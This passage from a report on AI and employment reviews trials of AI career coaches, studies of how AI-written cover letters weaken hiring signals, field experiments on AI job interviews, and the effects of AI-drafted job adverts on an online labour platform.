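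*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a larger experiment by Soh and colleagues, who ran it first with students and then with a US online sample. Participants spent four days on career exercises, either in conversation with GPT-4o or alone in an online journal. Those who talked to the model ended up less committed to their career plans. This could help someone about to train for a declining occupation, but harm someone who only needed to persist. Without later data on participants' jobs, it is hard to tell which was more common.

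### Trials that will measure employment

The Kenyan trial of Compass comes closest to an answer. It randomly assigned about 4,000 young job seekers equally among Compass, a human mentor, both or neither. In the two groups using Compass, a second lottery decides whether Compass stops at a recommendation or continues with the planning conversation. The recommendation is produced the same way in both cases, so the trial can measure what encouragement adds to information. Human advisers usually provide the two together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

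The intervention was due to end in September 2026, and the main survey takes place six to nine months after treatment, so employment results are unlikely before 2027. The outcomes include paid work, monthly earnings and how well people's jobs match the preferences they stated at the start. The trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.084 standard deviations on a combined index of employment and earnings. If half the participants would have had work without Compass, that is roughly a four-percentage-point rise in employment. The Dutch emails in the previous section raised employment by 2.9 points, so Compass could do the same and the trial could still find no statistically significant effect. Because the lottery is among individuals, the trial cannot measure how much of any gain comes from participants taking jobs that other people would have got.

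AIR and Per Scholas are studying tools aimed more directly at getting a job. One adapts CVs, another gives interview practice, and a third compares a CV with the skills in a job description. They are first trying five combinations of tools and staff support, and will then introduce one version across Per Scholas sites. In this final phase they will track how many learners find jobs, how long that takes and what they earn, but AIR calls it an implementation study and describes no randomised control group. If learners found work faster in 2028 than before, better hiring conditions could be the reason. The final report is due in summer 2028, according to AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI*.

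*Job Seekers' Beliefs and Labor Market Demand* (Kelley, 2025), another registered trial, offers people in two employment programmes an AI platform that builds a profile of their skills and recommends training. Its designers hope that better information will help people find jobs sooner and keep them longer.

### ChatGPT and GOV.UK

Companies and governments have begun offering career tools without waiting for these results. In June 2026 OpenAI added job search to ChatGPT for US users, including free users. ChatGPT shows live vacancies and freelance work from Indeed, Upwork, Appcast and the wider web, matched to the user's experience, skills and goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform*. Users apply on the original site. A separate tool writes a CV or adapts one to a particular job. It is available worldwide, but only in English and on the web.

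OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use these tools or what happens to their applications. Even with personalised results, people with similar experience and goals may see the same job adverts, so some applicants may still crowd out others.

Fortune's *AI makes it harder to land a job* (2025) describes a more ambitious product that OpenAI had announced earlier, a jobs platform that would match employers with candidates who have AI skills. It reports that a spokesperson thought the platform could be ready by mid-2026. There was no public sign of a launch by early December. ChatGPT's job search overlaps with the planned platform, but it sends people to other companies' adverts and does not let employers search for candidates.

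The UK government has several overlapping projects, but only GOV.UK Chat has published results. It answers questions about government services and is not a job coach. It now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service (GDS) released it to GOV.UK app users in March 2026 and announced it publicly in May, according to *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Two earlier pilots had more than 10,000 users. GDS reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that 90 per cent of answers were accurate, up from 76 per cent in its earliest test. Many of the rest answered only part of the question.

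GOV.UK Chat draws only on published government guidance, which reduces the risk of invented facts but leaves some questions unanswered. It answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope. GDS also reports that 73 per cent of users in a follow-up survey found it useful, but the survey seems to have had only 45 responses, which would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

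In a separate project, Anthropic is helping the UK government build an assistant for job seekers. Anthropic plans for it to give career advice, help people get training, direct them to the right services and, if they agree, remember earlier conversations. Its use will be optional, and the pilot was due to begin in 2026, according to FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*. GDS (2025) advertised a contract for what appears to be the same project, expected to run until October 2026 with a possible extension to April 2027. No user numbers or results seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the pilot has started. If the trials succeed, the government could begin a national rollout in late 2027, according to its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*.

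The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's jobcentres, has launched its own conversational tool to identify what people need, a CV builder and a tool for making action plans. *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*, from the CDI, the professional body for careers advisers, describes these as part of a new service that combines jobcentres with careers advice. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, has also announced a "job centre in your pocket", which HRreview's *‘Job centre in your pocket’ plan raises questions over role of AI* describes as a personalised tool for finding opportunities and understanding one's skills. This may be the Anthropic assistant under another name, or a further version of the DWP's tools.

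### Cost and access

None of these projects has published a reliable cost per user. PathPilot received about C$1.47 million, which would be C$294 each for 5,000 users or about C$15 each for 100,000, before counting staff time at the organisations that use it. The cost per user depends mostly on how many people use the chatbot, because building it costs far more than offering it to one more person. GDS estimated the value of the contract for its job-seeker assistant at £0, but a free pilot is a poor guide to the cost of running a national service.

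Human guidance gets little cheaper per person as it scales. The Kenyan trial offers roughly 2,000 people a mentor for up to six half-hour sessions each, which could take up to 6,000 hours of mentors' time. The researcher plans to compare what AI and human guidance each achieve for the same budget. By that measure, Compass could be the better choice even if it helps each person less, provided that it helps them at all. It would compare less favourably if the people who most need help do not use it.

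Many job seekers may not use a language model as a career coach. In the British trial with long-term unemployed people, many of those eligible never searched on the site. A government pilot in Barnsley, in the north of England, teaches job seekers to use AI to find vacancies and prepare applications. It is for people already comfortable with everyday technology, according to the UK government's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*. That is a sensible group to start with, but success with them would be weak evidence that the training would work for someone who has never filled in an online form.

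Language is another barrier. A Polish speaker in Leeds who wants help with a CV can use ChatGPT's tool only in English. Language models can work in many languages, so OpenAI could remove this limit. Such a person may also have the most to gain, since users and advisers thought newcomers to Canada and people early in their careers benefited most from PathPilot. These groups need help with local conventions for CVs and interviews, which a general model can explain. PathPilot was less useful to people in specialised fields, who need to know about particular licences and local employers.

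There is less evidence about disabled people, because none of these coaches appears to have separate published results for them. Some may find it easier to type to a chatbot at their own pace than to attend an appointment or telephone an adviser. Others may struggle with a long written conversation, or need an adviser to negotiate changes to a job with an employer. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, argues that face-to-face support remains essential for people furthest from work. *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026) sets out the DWP's principle of "digital where possible, human when needed". To apply it, jobcentres will have to notice who has stopped using the chatbot and still have enough advisers to call them.

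## AI-written applications and what employers learn from them

Career coaches, chatbots and job sites can now write a cover letter that reads as if the applicant had studied the vacancy closely. Such a letter may help one applicant get an interview, but if most applicants have one, employers may no longer learn much from letters. Much of the evidence on both effects comes from online freelance platforms, where researchers can observe every application and every hire.

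### What a tailored letter tells an employer

Suppose the insurer receives 100 applications for its claims job, and half of the applicants would be good at it. Before language models, 80 per cent of the able applicants send a letter tailored to the job, and so do 20 per cent of the rest. The insurer therefore gets 40 tailored letters from able applicants and 10 from the others. It cannot observe ability, but it can infer that an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of being able if the letter is tailored and a 20 per cent chance if it is generic. If it interviews ten people who sent tailored letters, about eight will be able.

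A cover letter is informative because writing it takes some applicants more effort than others. An applicant who understands claims work can explain in half an hour why she would suit the job. Someone who doesn't might need an evening, and will often send a generic letter instead. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how such differences can keep a signal credible even though everybody would like to send it.

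Once a language model tailors everyone's letter, tailoring no longer helps the insurer tell able applicants from the rest. Each of the 100 applicants still has a 50 per cent chance of being able, so the insurer will find about five able people in ten interviews.

Letters become less informative well before everyone uses a model. If half of the applicants who would have sent a generic letter use a model to tailor it, the insurer gets 45 tailored letters from able applicants and 30 from the others, so an applicant who sends a tailored letter has a 60 per cent chance of being able. An able applicant who still writes her own tailored letter therefore looks less promising than before.

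### When AI could make letters more informative

Letters could instead become more informative if AI mainly helped able applicants. Suppose it raised the share of able applicants with a tailored letter from 80 to 96 per cent and left the share among other applicants unchanged. An applicant with a tailored letter would then have an 83 per cent chance of being able, compared with 5 per cent for one with a generic letter.

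Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out the general condition. In their model, the quality of a letter is the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. The employer's average squared error in judging expertise is (1 − ρ²)*V*, where *V* is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the letter. Everyone makes the same effort in this model, so

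ρ² = (*V* + *C*)² / [*V*(*V* + *B* + 2*C* + *N*)].

*B* is the variance of the boost from AI, *N* is the variance of luck, and *C* is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more.

Let *V* and *N* both be 1. Without AI, ρ² is 1/2. If the boost varies just as much (*B* = 1) but has nothing to do with expertise (*C* = 0), ρ² falls to 1/3, because the employer cannot tell a good applicant from one whom the AI happened to help a lot. If *C* is 0.5, ρ² rises to 9/16 and letters become more informative than they were without AI. The break-even point is about 0.37. Experts therefore have to gain a good deal more than other people, since a slight advantage would not make up for the extra noise. (In principle, AI could also help screening by making experts' letters so much worse that a bad letter became a sign of expertise, but this is unlikely.)

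*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments from 2023 that measured how well people could judge a writer's expertise from pitches written with and without ChatGPT. About half of the 343 writers had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both, and wrote pitches for jobs in each field. The rest were entrepreneurs who pitched business ideas inside and outside their own sector. All of them wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

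Pitches written with ChatGPT got slightly better ratings and were more alike. Screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the measure. The evaluators clearly became less certain, but the evidence that they were more often wrong is weaker. The average squared error barely rose, from 0.30 to 0.31, and the increase is significant only on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy had little room to fall because the evaluators were not good at the task to begin with. Across all the pitches, they gave 36 per cent of those by experts and 32 per cent of those by non-experts a better than 60 per cent chance of coming from an expert.

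The exception was writers from countries where English is not a main language. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, perhaps because they knew the English terms of their field and could direct it better. Evaluators seem to have judged these writers more accurately when the writers had access to ChatGPT, although this is clear on only one of the two measures of accuracy.

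### What one applicant gains

The largest trial of help with applications predates ChatGPT. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, studied a tool that suggested corrections to the CVs of people joining an online labour platform. An earlier version of the paper (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; Emma Wiles then published as Emma van Inwegen) reports that the trial allocated 480,948 job seekers in June and July 2021 and that the main analysis covers 194,700 of them. Employers hired those with the tool 8 per cent more often, in relative terms, and at 10 per cent higher wages.

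Employers who hired jobseekers given the writing tool seemed no less satisfied, which is hard to explain if the tool had merely disguised weak applicants. Wiles and colleagues conclude that this supports a "clarity view" of writing, in which clear writing helps employers see what an applicant can do, over a "signaling view". But the tool only tidied up what people had written about themselves. A language model can also invent a reason for wanting the job, so the result may not carry over. Some of the extra hires may also have come at the expense of applicants without the tool, since it was assigned by lottery to individuals who could have been competing for the same jobs.

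In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested a language model with 137 students at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. Each student had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and had a short lesson in writing prompts. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

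The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Weaker letters improved most. The gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters deciding whom to interview cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and neither improved noticeably, although most students asked ChatGPT for help with the part about motivation. The ChatGPT letters had nearly 40 per cent fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, but they used longer words and were harder to read.

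The recruiters were no more inclined to invite these students to an interview, but this result is imprecise. Recruiters gave 28 per cent of the control group's applications a high chance of an interview, and the confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT would allow a share anywhere from about 14 to 48 per cent. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. If a student first answered a current model's questions about her reasons for applying, it might well write a better paragraph on motivation.

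The best evidence on actual callbacks comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. In April 2023 the platform gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a given job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without the button in a difference-in-differences analysis of 2.5 million bids. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job advert.

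Access to the button made letters more tailored and raised the callback rate by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7 per cent. For letters written with the tool, the estimated gain is 3.6 points, an increase of about half. Cui and colleagues describe the gain from access as significant only at the 10 per cent level, but their reported standard error of 0.20 points implies a level of about 3 per cent. The estimates for job offers are too imprecise to be useful.

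The callback result warrants caution for two reasons that matter more than its significance level. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the button appeared, and workers on the more expensive plans may have been quicker to start using GPT-4. Cui and colleagues adjust for this by assuming that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month. Without that adjustment the estimate is twice as large, so it depends heavily on the assumption. The gain in callbacks also faded after two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored.

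Crowding out matters here too. About 85 per cent of all bids came from workers with access to the button. If employers had a fixed number of callbacks to give, the 0.43-point gap would consist of a gain of less than 0.07 points for workers with access and a loss of nearly 0.37 points for those without it. The number of callbacks was probably not entirely fixed, but the example shows how such a gap can come mostly from losses among workers without access.

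As in the Dutch experiment, people who had written poorly tailored letters before improved the most. Cui and colleagues say in one place that the best writers gained half as much as the weakest, and in another that they gained about a quarter less. Most users changed little in the AI-written letters and sent more than three-quarters of them within a minute of pressing the button. When a worker spent three and a half minutes longer than usual before sending a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.3 percentage points higher, on a base of 0.6 per cent. Editing may not be the cause, since people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

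### What happens to the signal

Before Freelancer.com added a button that generated cover letters with AI, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 0.65 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards the advantage was about 0.32 points, a fall of 51 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79 per cent. Workers had used the button for only 17 per cent of the letters, but others were presumably using ChatGPT. Employers could not tell which letters came from a model, so they had reason to trust all tailored letters less.

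Another possible explanation is that employers still valued tailoring, but shared words became a worse measure of it because a model can repeat the advert's vocabulary without saying anything relevant. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a measure less open to this objection. They studied coding jobs on the same platform from 2021 to 2024 and had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the purpose of the task. They counted a letter as untailored if it was nearly identical to another by the same person.

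Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when a typical bid was about $150. More tailored letters also took more effort, which Galdin and Silbert measured as the time between opening the advert and applying. Applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored letter dropped sharply. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took more time were less tailored. A tailored letter also no longer predicted that the applicant would complete the job.

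Recruiters cannot easily restore the signal by spotting AI-written letters. In a second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 401 recruiters graded letters from the first one. Those who had to guess which students had used ChatGPT were right 49 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. When the researchers told recruiters which letters were which, they did not mark down the ChatGPT letters, but they gave better marks to the best letters written without it. This last result depends on very few letters, because the experiment used only twelve, and only two of the best were by students without ChatGPT. (Screening software may react differently from human recruiters, since some language models favour text like their own.)

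### Who would be hired if letters meant nothing

Employers may not hire worse people just because the signal is weaker. To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions, fitted to real data. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, neither of which employers can observe. Able workers find it easier to write a tailored letter. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter, and the employer weighs the price, the letter and the worker's reputation.

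They estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT. First they calculated how the chance of being hired varied with price and effort. They then inferred the ability and cost that would have made each worker's choices sensible. For instance, a worker who spent a long time on a letter and still asked a high price probably had high ability and high costs. Finally, they estimated that employers would pay about $52 for a one-standard-deviation increase in ability.

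Finally, Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring without letters, so that employers could see only prices and reputations. Workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when competition is mainly about price. Reputation did not make up for the missing letters, because everything else employers could observe about a worker explained only about 3 per cent of the estimated differences in ability.

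The 19 and 14 per cent are therefore not counts of people hired after ChatGPT. The same data do contain some measurements from that period:

| | Measured after ChatGPT, compared with before | Simulated with letters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for which the employer hired someone | 3% lower | 1.5% lower |
| Pay | Winning bids 5% lower | Average wages 5% lower |
| Job completion rate | 1% lower | Not reported |
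| Hiring of the most able fifth | Not measured | 19% lower |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Not measured | 14% higher |

The similar figures for pay do not confirm the model, because bids in general fell by 4 per cent and many things besides letters changed between the two periods. The simulation also assumes that letters became completely worthless and that employers found nothing to replace them, so it probably overstates the effect on who gets hired. Galdin and Silbert's measure of ability is also weak. They inferred it from how people applied, and someone may spend longer on a letter because the job interests them or they have more free time that week.

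Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs on Freelancer.com that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. This is compatible with the simulation, because a 1.5 per cent fall in hiring would be hard to see in a chart of weekly figures, and the total doesn't show who got the jobs. The insurer in the example would still fill its vacancy, but would be more likely to choose someone who is bad at the job. The nearly unchanged completion rate is more reassuring, since worse workers would probably leave more jobs unfinished. But completion is a crude measure of quality, and AI may have helped weaker workers finish jobs they couldn't have finished before.

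Estimates of the total loss are small. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the combined gains of workers and employers fall by 1 per cent. Workers' gains fall by 4 per cent, while employers' gains rise by less than 1 per cent. Abbas Nejad and colleagues simulated a market for graduates in which the best applicants normally go to the best firms, and estimated the loss at up to 0.8 per cent. In both simulations, the larger effect is on who gets which job.

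### More applications for each job

Language models also make it quicker to apply, so employers may have more letters to read while learning less from each. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, up to July 2024. The share of jobs filled was 97 per cent of its earlier level, but each job received 2.17 times as many applications, so an application's chance of success fell to about 45 per cent of its earlier level (0.97/2.17).

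The increase came mostly from more people applying. The number of workers applying for these jobs rose by 46 per cent, even though the second period was about three months shorter, while each worker sent 23 per cent more applications than before. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from 13 to 21 per cent. A tool that writes the letter could have encouraged some of these newcomers, especially those not confident in English. Others may have come because they had lost work elsewhere, and the figures do not separate the two groups.

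LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen by 45 per cent in a year, according to a New York Times article cited by Cui and colleagues. Many people attribute the increase to AI, but applications also rise when employers hire slowly, as they have in the United States.

An AI agent can find an advert, adapt a CV, fill in the form and submit it without anyone reading the advert. Freelancer.com's records give a rough idea of how common automation was before such agents. For many applications, Galdin and Silbert found either no record that the worker had opened the advert or a time too short for a person to have read it. They think these workers were probably using programs that collect adverts through the platform's data connection. They could not obtain a plausible reading time for about 40 per cent of applications before ChatGPT, compared with 24 per cent afterwards. Some automation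 was therefore already common before language models, and it did not obviously increase by mid-2024. These figures predate the agents of 2026, which can also fill in forms on employers' own websites.

For one person, sending twice as many applications is a sensible response to a lower success rate. If everyone does it, the success rate halves again and employers have twice as much to read. Freelancer.com limits workers' monthly bids, to 6 for free members and 100 on the cheapest plan that included the AI tool in 2023. Applications per job doubled despite these limits. A tighter limit would force workers to choose between jobs, so an application would at least show that the worker preferred that job to others.

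### Track records and other replacements

An employer with 60 similar letters has to choose on some other basis, and the easiest is what applicants have done before. Freelancer.com ranks workers mainly on past reviews, and the link between a worker's ranking and the chance of a callback grew by about 5 per cent after the AI tool appeared. The ranking did not become a better predictor of who got the job. The shift is small, and part of it may have come from employers reading only the top of longer lists, since the platform shows the highest-ranked workers first.

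People without a track record could lose the most from such a shift, including school leavers, recent immigrants whose experience an employer cannot easily check, and people changing occupation. The hotel receptionist's CV shows no experience of handling claims, but her letter could explain that she had spent ten years calming angry customers and sorting out disputed bills. If the insurer no longer believes such letters, she falls behind anyone who has worked in insurance, even people who did the job badly. The advice to change occupation that the earlier trials tested would then be harder to follow, though none of these studies measured the effect on career changers.

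Able people who write their own letters also lose, because employers cannot distinguish them from users of AI. In the second Dutch experiment, 49 per cent of recruiters favoured requiring applicants to disclose whether they had used a language model. But recruiters cannot check the answer, and if they reward people who say no, more applicants will deny using one.

Employers could instead look for evidence that is harder to produce with a model. In the *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* experiments, evaluators said they would pay 6 to 9 per cent more for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT. In the hiring part of a separate survey, respondents most often preferred an interview as the replacement. Interviews take far more time than letters, so an employer with twice as many applicants can interview a smaller share of them, unless software conducts the interviews, as in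 the experiments in the next section.

In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a project before offering the rest. That would work better for projects on a website than for a permanent job in claims, since few people can leave a job for a two-week trial. Platforms could also use AI to find workers who have completed the most jobs like the one on offer, or to question applicants about the details of the work. Searching by completed jobs would favour people with long records even more. A questionnaire would let the receptionist show how she would handle a disputed claim, provided she answered it herself and didn't use a chatbot.

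## Field experiments on AI interviews and AI-written job adverts

AI interviews let employers who no longer trust cover letters interview far more applicants. They can also shift work to applicants, who may have to do an interview at a stage where they once only sent a CV. Researchers have tested AI interviews on people applying for real jobs, and AI-drafted adverts on employers posting their first job on a freelance platform.

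### Seventy thousand applications in the Philippines

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared PSG's human interviewers with a voice agent, which combines a language model with software for recognising and producing speech. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones: 40,103 to the AI, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

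The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, from the applicant's commute to career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

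| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include applicants whose AI interview went wrong. Applicants refused to continue talking to an AI in 5 per cent of the AI's interviews, and the system failed in 7 per cent. PSG's recruiters had expected worse results. Of those asked, 61 per cent predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15 per cent predicted that they would lead to more offers.

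The AI interviews led to a gain after one month because more people started work. Among those who started, 82 per cent in both groups stayed at least a month. That is a good result, because an employer that simply lowered its standards would expect to lose more of the extra hires. But a month is a short time, even in an industry where up to 60 per cent of workers leave each year.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the July 2026 version of the paper, report the same 12 per cent rise in offers. They add that the people hired were no less productive, which the 2025 version did not report, and they put more emphasis on how consistent the AI's interviews were. The retention figure varies slightly. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast about a later draft, give a gain of 18 per cent after four months, rather than 17 per cent after one. The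 research plan, which Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered as *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, named retention as an outcome but did not fix a period. The figures are too similar for this to matter much. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. Some may have done so because it was available at any hour rather than because they liked talking to it more. The AI also called people who did not reply to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have raised its share. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on both parts of the test, so an employer could treat the choice as a signal of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that models this. In the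 model, employers who use the signal make better hires, and able applicants gain while weaker ones lose.

### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants also used a richer vocabulary with the AI and had more exchanges with it, and both predict an offer when a human holds the interview. Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's approach "controlled variance", meaning it follows the guide closely while responding to each person. Human interviewers vary more, which makes applicants harder to compare. If one recruiter asks about night shifts and another spends ten minutes on career goals, the two transcripts differ partly because of the recruiters.

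The transcripts fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. The AI may therefore have covered some of its extra topics because it kept interviewing people whom a recruiter would already have rejected.

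Speed may also have helped. Among remote applicants who were later hired, AI interviews took place about half a day after the application on average, compared with nearly two days for interviews with human recruiters. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the possibility that people may interview better while they are still keen. An employer who buys the software gets both faster scheduling and more consistent questions, so knowing which one helped matters more for explaining the result than for deciding whether to use AI.

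Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards applicants they had not interviewed themselves. They gave the AI's interviewees fewer low scores and more middling ones, but no more high scores. They also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test when making offers. But leniency alone should have led to worse hires, and among those who started the job, the AI's interviewees were as likely to stay as the recruiters' own, which is some evidence against that explanation.

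### Who completes an AI interview

In the Philippines, the AI replaced an interview that applicants would have had anyway. Other employers add an AI interview before a recruiter looks at the application, which changes who remains in the applicant pool.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI interviewer made by the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. Recruiters get a report that rates each skill on a four-point scale.

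In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technology jobs and 1,108 completed the interview. A lottery assigned half of those who completed it to recruiters who saw the report as well as the CV, and half to recruiters who saw only the CV and an automated score based on it. A hiring manager who did not know about the two groups then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The estimated gain is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be from about 1 to 34 points.

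The second experiment covered 34,493 applications for a junior programming job. The platform invited one group of applicants to an AI interview before recruiters saw their applications, and sent the other group's applications straight to recruiters. Finalists from the first group had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference also combines the effect of better information with the effect of applicants dropping out.

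The reports may have helped by exposing exaggerated CVs. About 21 per cent of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill of which the AI found no sign. An independent expert who watched 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's judgements on whether a person had a skill. In older data from the platform, the reports added most for junior candidates. For junior jobs, predictions made without the report ranked a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed 62 per cent of the time. Adding the report raised this to 79 per cent. For other jobs, it raised the figure from 78 to 86 per cent. Aka and colleagues have no data on performance after hiring, so these results don't show whether the reports help predict who will do the job well.

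About three-quarters of those invited did not complete the interview. In the first experiment, the 1,108 people who completed it spent 35 minutes each, or roughly 650 hours in total, for four advertised jobs. Completing it may show how much people want to find work. In the second experiment, 21 per cent of those who completed the interview but failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 16 per cent of those who never completed it. However, people who finish interviews may also be more diligent about updating their profiles. The interview may show the effort that a tailored letter once did, since someone who sends hundreds of automated applications is unlikely to give each employer half an hour.

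An extra interview can also drive away applicants the employer wants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions by audio or video and nobody responds. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53 per cent. A live online interview with a person cut it by 17 points, but that group had only 94 people.

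Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment, more than 600 people interested in such jobs responded to descriptions of the hiring process. They assumed that an employer would invite more candidates to a recorded interview than to a live one, which made their own chances look worse, and they considered recorded interviews less fair.

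Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would be good at the job, and asks all of them for a recorded interview. If 30 per cent of the able applicants and 40 per cent of the others complete it, 15 able people and 20 others remain. The share of able applicants has dropped from 50 to 43 per cent before anyone has assessed an answer. The insurer could still fill one vacancy well if its assessment is good at picking out able applicants, but it could not fill 20 vacancies with able people because only 15 remain.

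Avery and colleagues also compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored 1,019 completed interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' employment and seniority a year later as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended too much on the first answer and bunched together. The AI gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. Other screening tools may behave differently, as the audits in the next section show.

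One reason for caution is that most of the hundred largest US companies use this tool, so some applicants may have met it again elsewhere. Its scores would then partly predict decisions that other employers made with the same software. The outcomes also come from LinkedIn and measure general success in the labour market, which may differ from performance in the jobs that Avery and colleagues advertised.

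### Adverts that take less effort to write

In June and July 2023, an online labour platform randomly offered some new employers help writing their first advert. The employers typed a sentence or two, and a language model wrote a draft that they could edit. One employer who wanted a spreadsheet of how often a search term appeared in business media got a full advert asking for research skills and attention to detail. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, analysed the results for 181,962 employers, who posted 50,125 jobs.

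Employers with access to the drafts were 20 per cent more likely to post a job, a gain of 6 percentage points. They spent about 40 per cent less time writing the advert, which took eight minutes without help. Each advert attracted 5 per cent more applications but was 18 per cent less likely to lead to a hire. The number of hires per employer did not change, because the extra adverts almost exactly offset the lower success rate (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98).

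Employers who have to describe a job from scratch will often give up unless they need the work done. If one sentence is enough, people who are only curious about who might apply can post too. Suppose 300 employers used to post adverts and 120 of them hired someone. If another 60 now post and none of them hires, the success rate falls from 40 to 33 per cent (120 of 360). This relative fall of 17 per cent is almost as large as the one on the platform.

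Wiles and Horton think the drafts also harmed adverts that employers would have posted anyway, because employers took less trouble to say exactly what they needed. The adverts did become more alike, and employers put less effort into looking for candidates. But the totals alone would prove this harm only if some of the extra adverts led to hires, which is likely but hard to measure.

Most of the harm falls on applicants. With fewer hires and more applications per advert, an application's chance of success fell by about 22 per cent (0.82/1.05 = 0.78). Adverts in the group with AI drafts received 106,565 more applications, with no increase in hires. Even if all 50,125 adverts in the experiment had saved their employers 3.2 minutes, employers would have saved only about 2,700 hours in total. Applicants would have lost more time than that if each extra application took over a minute and a half,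 unless they would otherwise have spent that time applying elsewhere.

These were small jobs from first-time employers, and posting one did not require a manager's approval. At most companies someone has to approve the salary before a vacancy exists, so drafting adverts faster is less likely to produce ones with no real job behind them. It could still make the adverts vaguer.

### Recruiters' own work

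AI interviews clearly replace work that recruiters would otherwise do. PSG's AI interviews had a median length of 9.6 minutes, so a thousand of that length would take a person 160 hours. Recruiters spend some of this time on review instead, since they have to read the transcript or listen to the recording before deciding.

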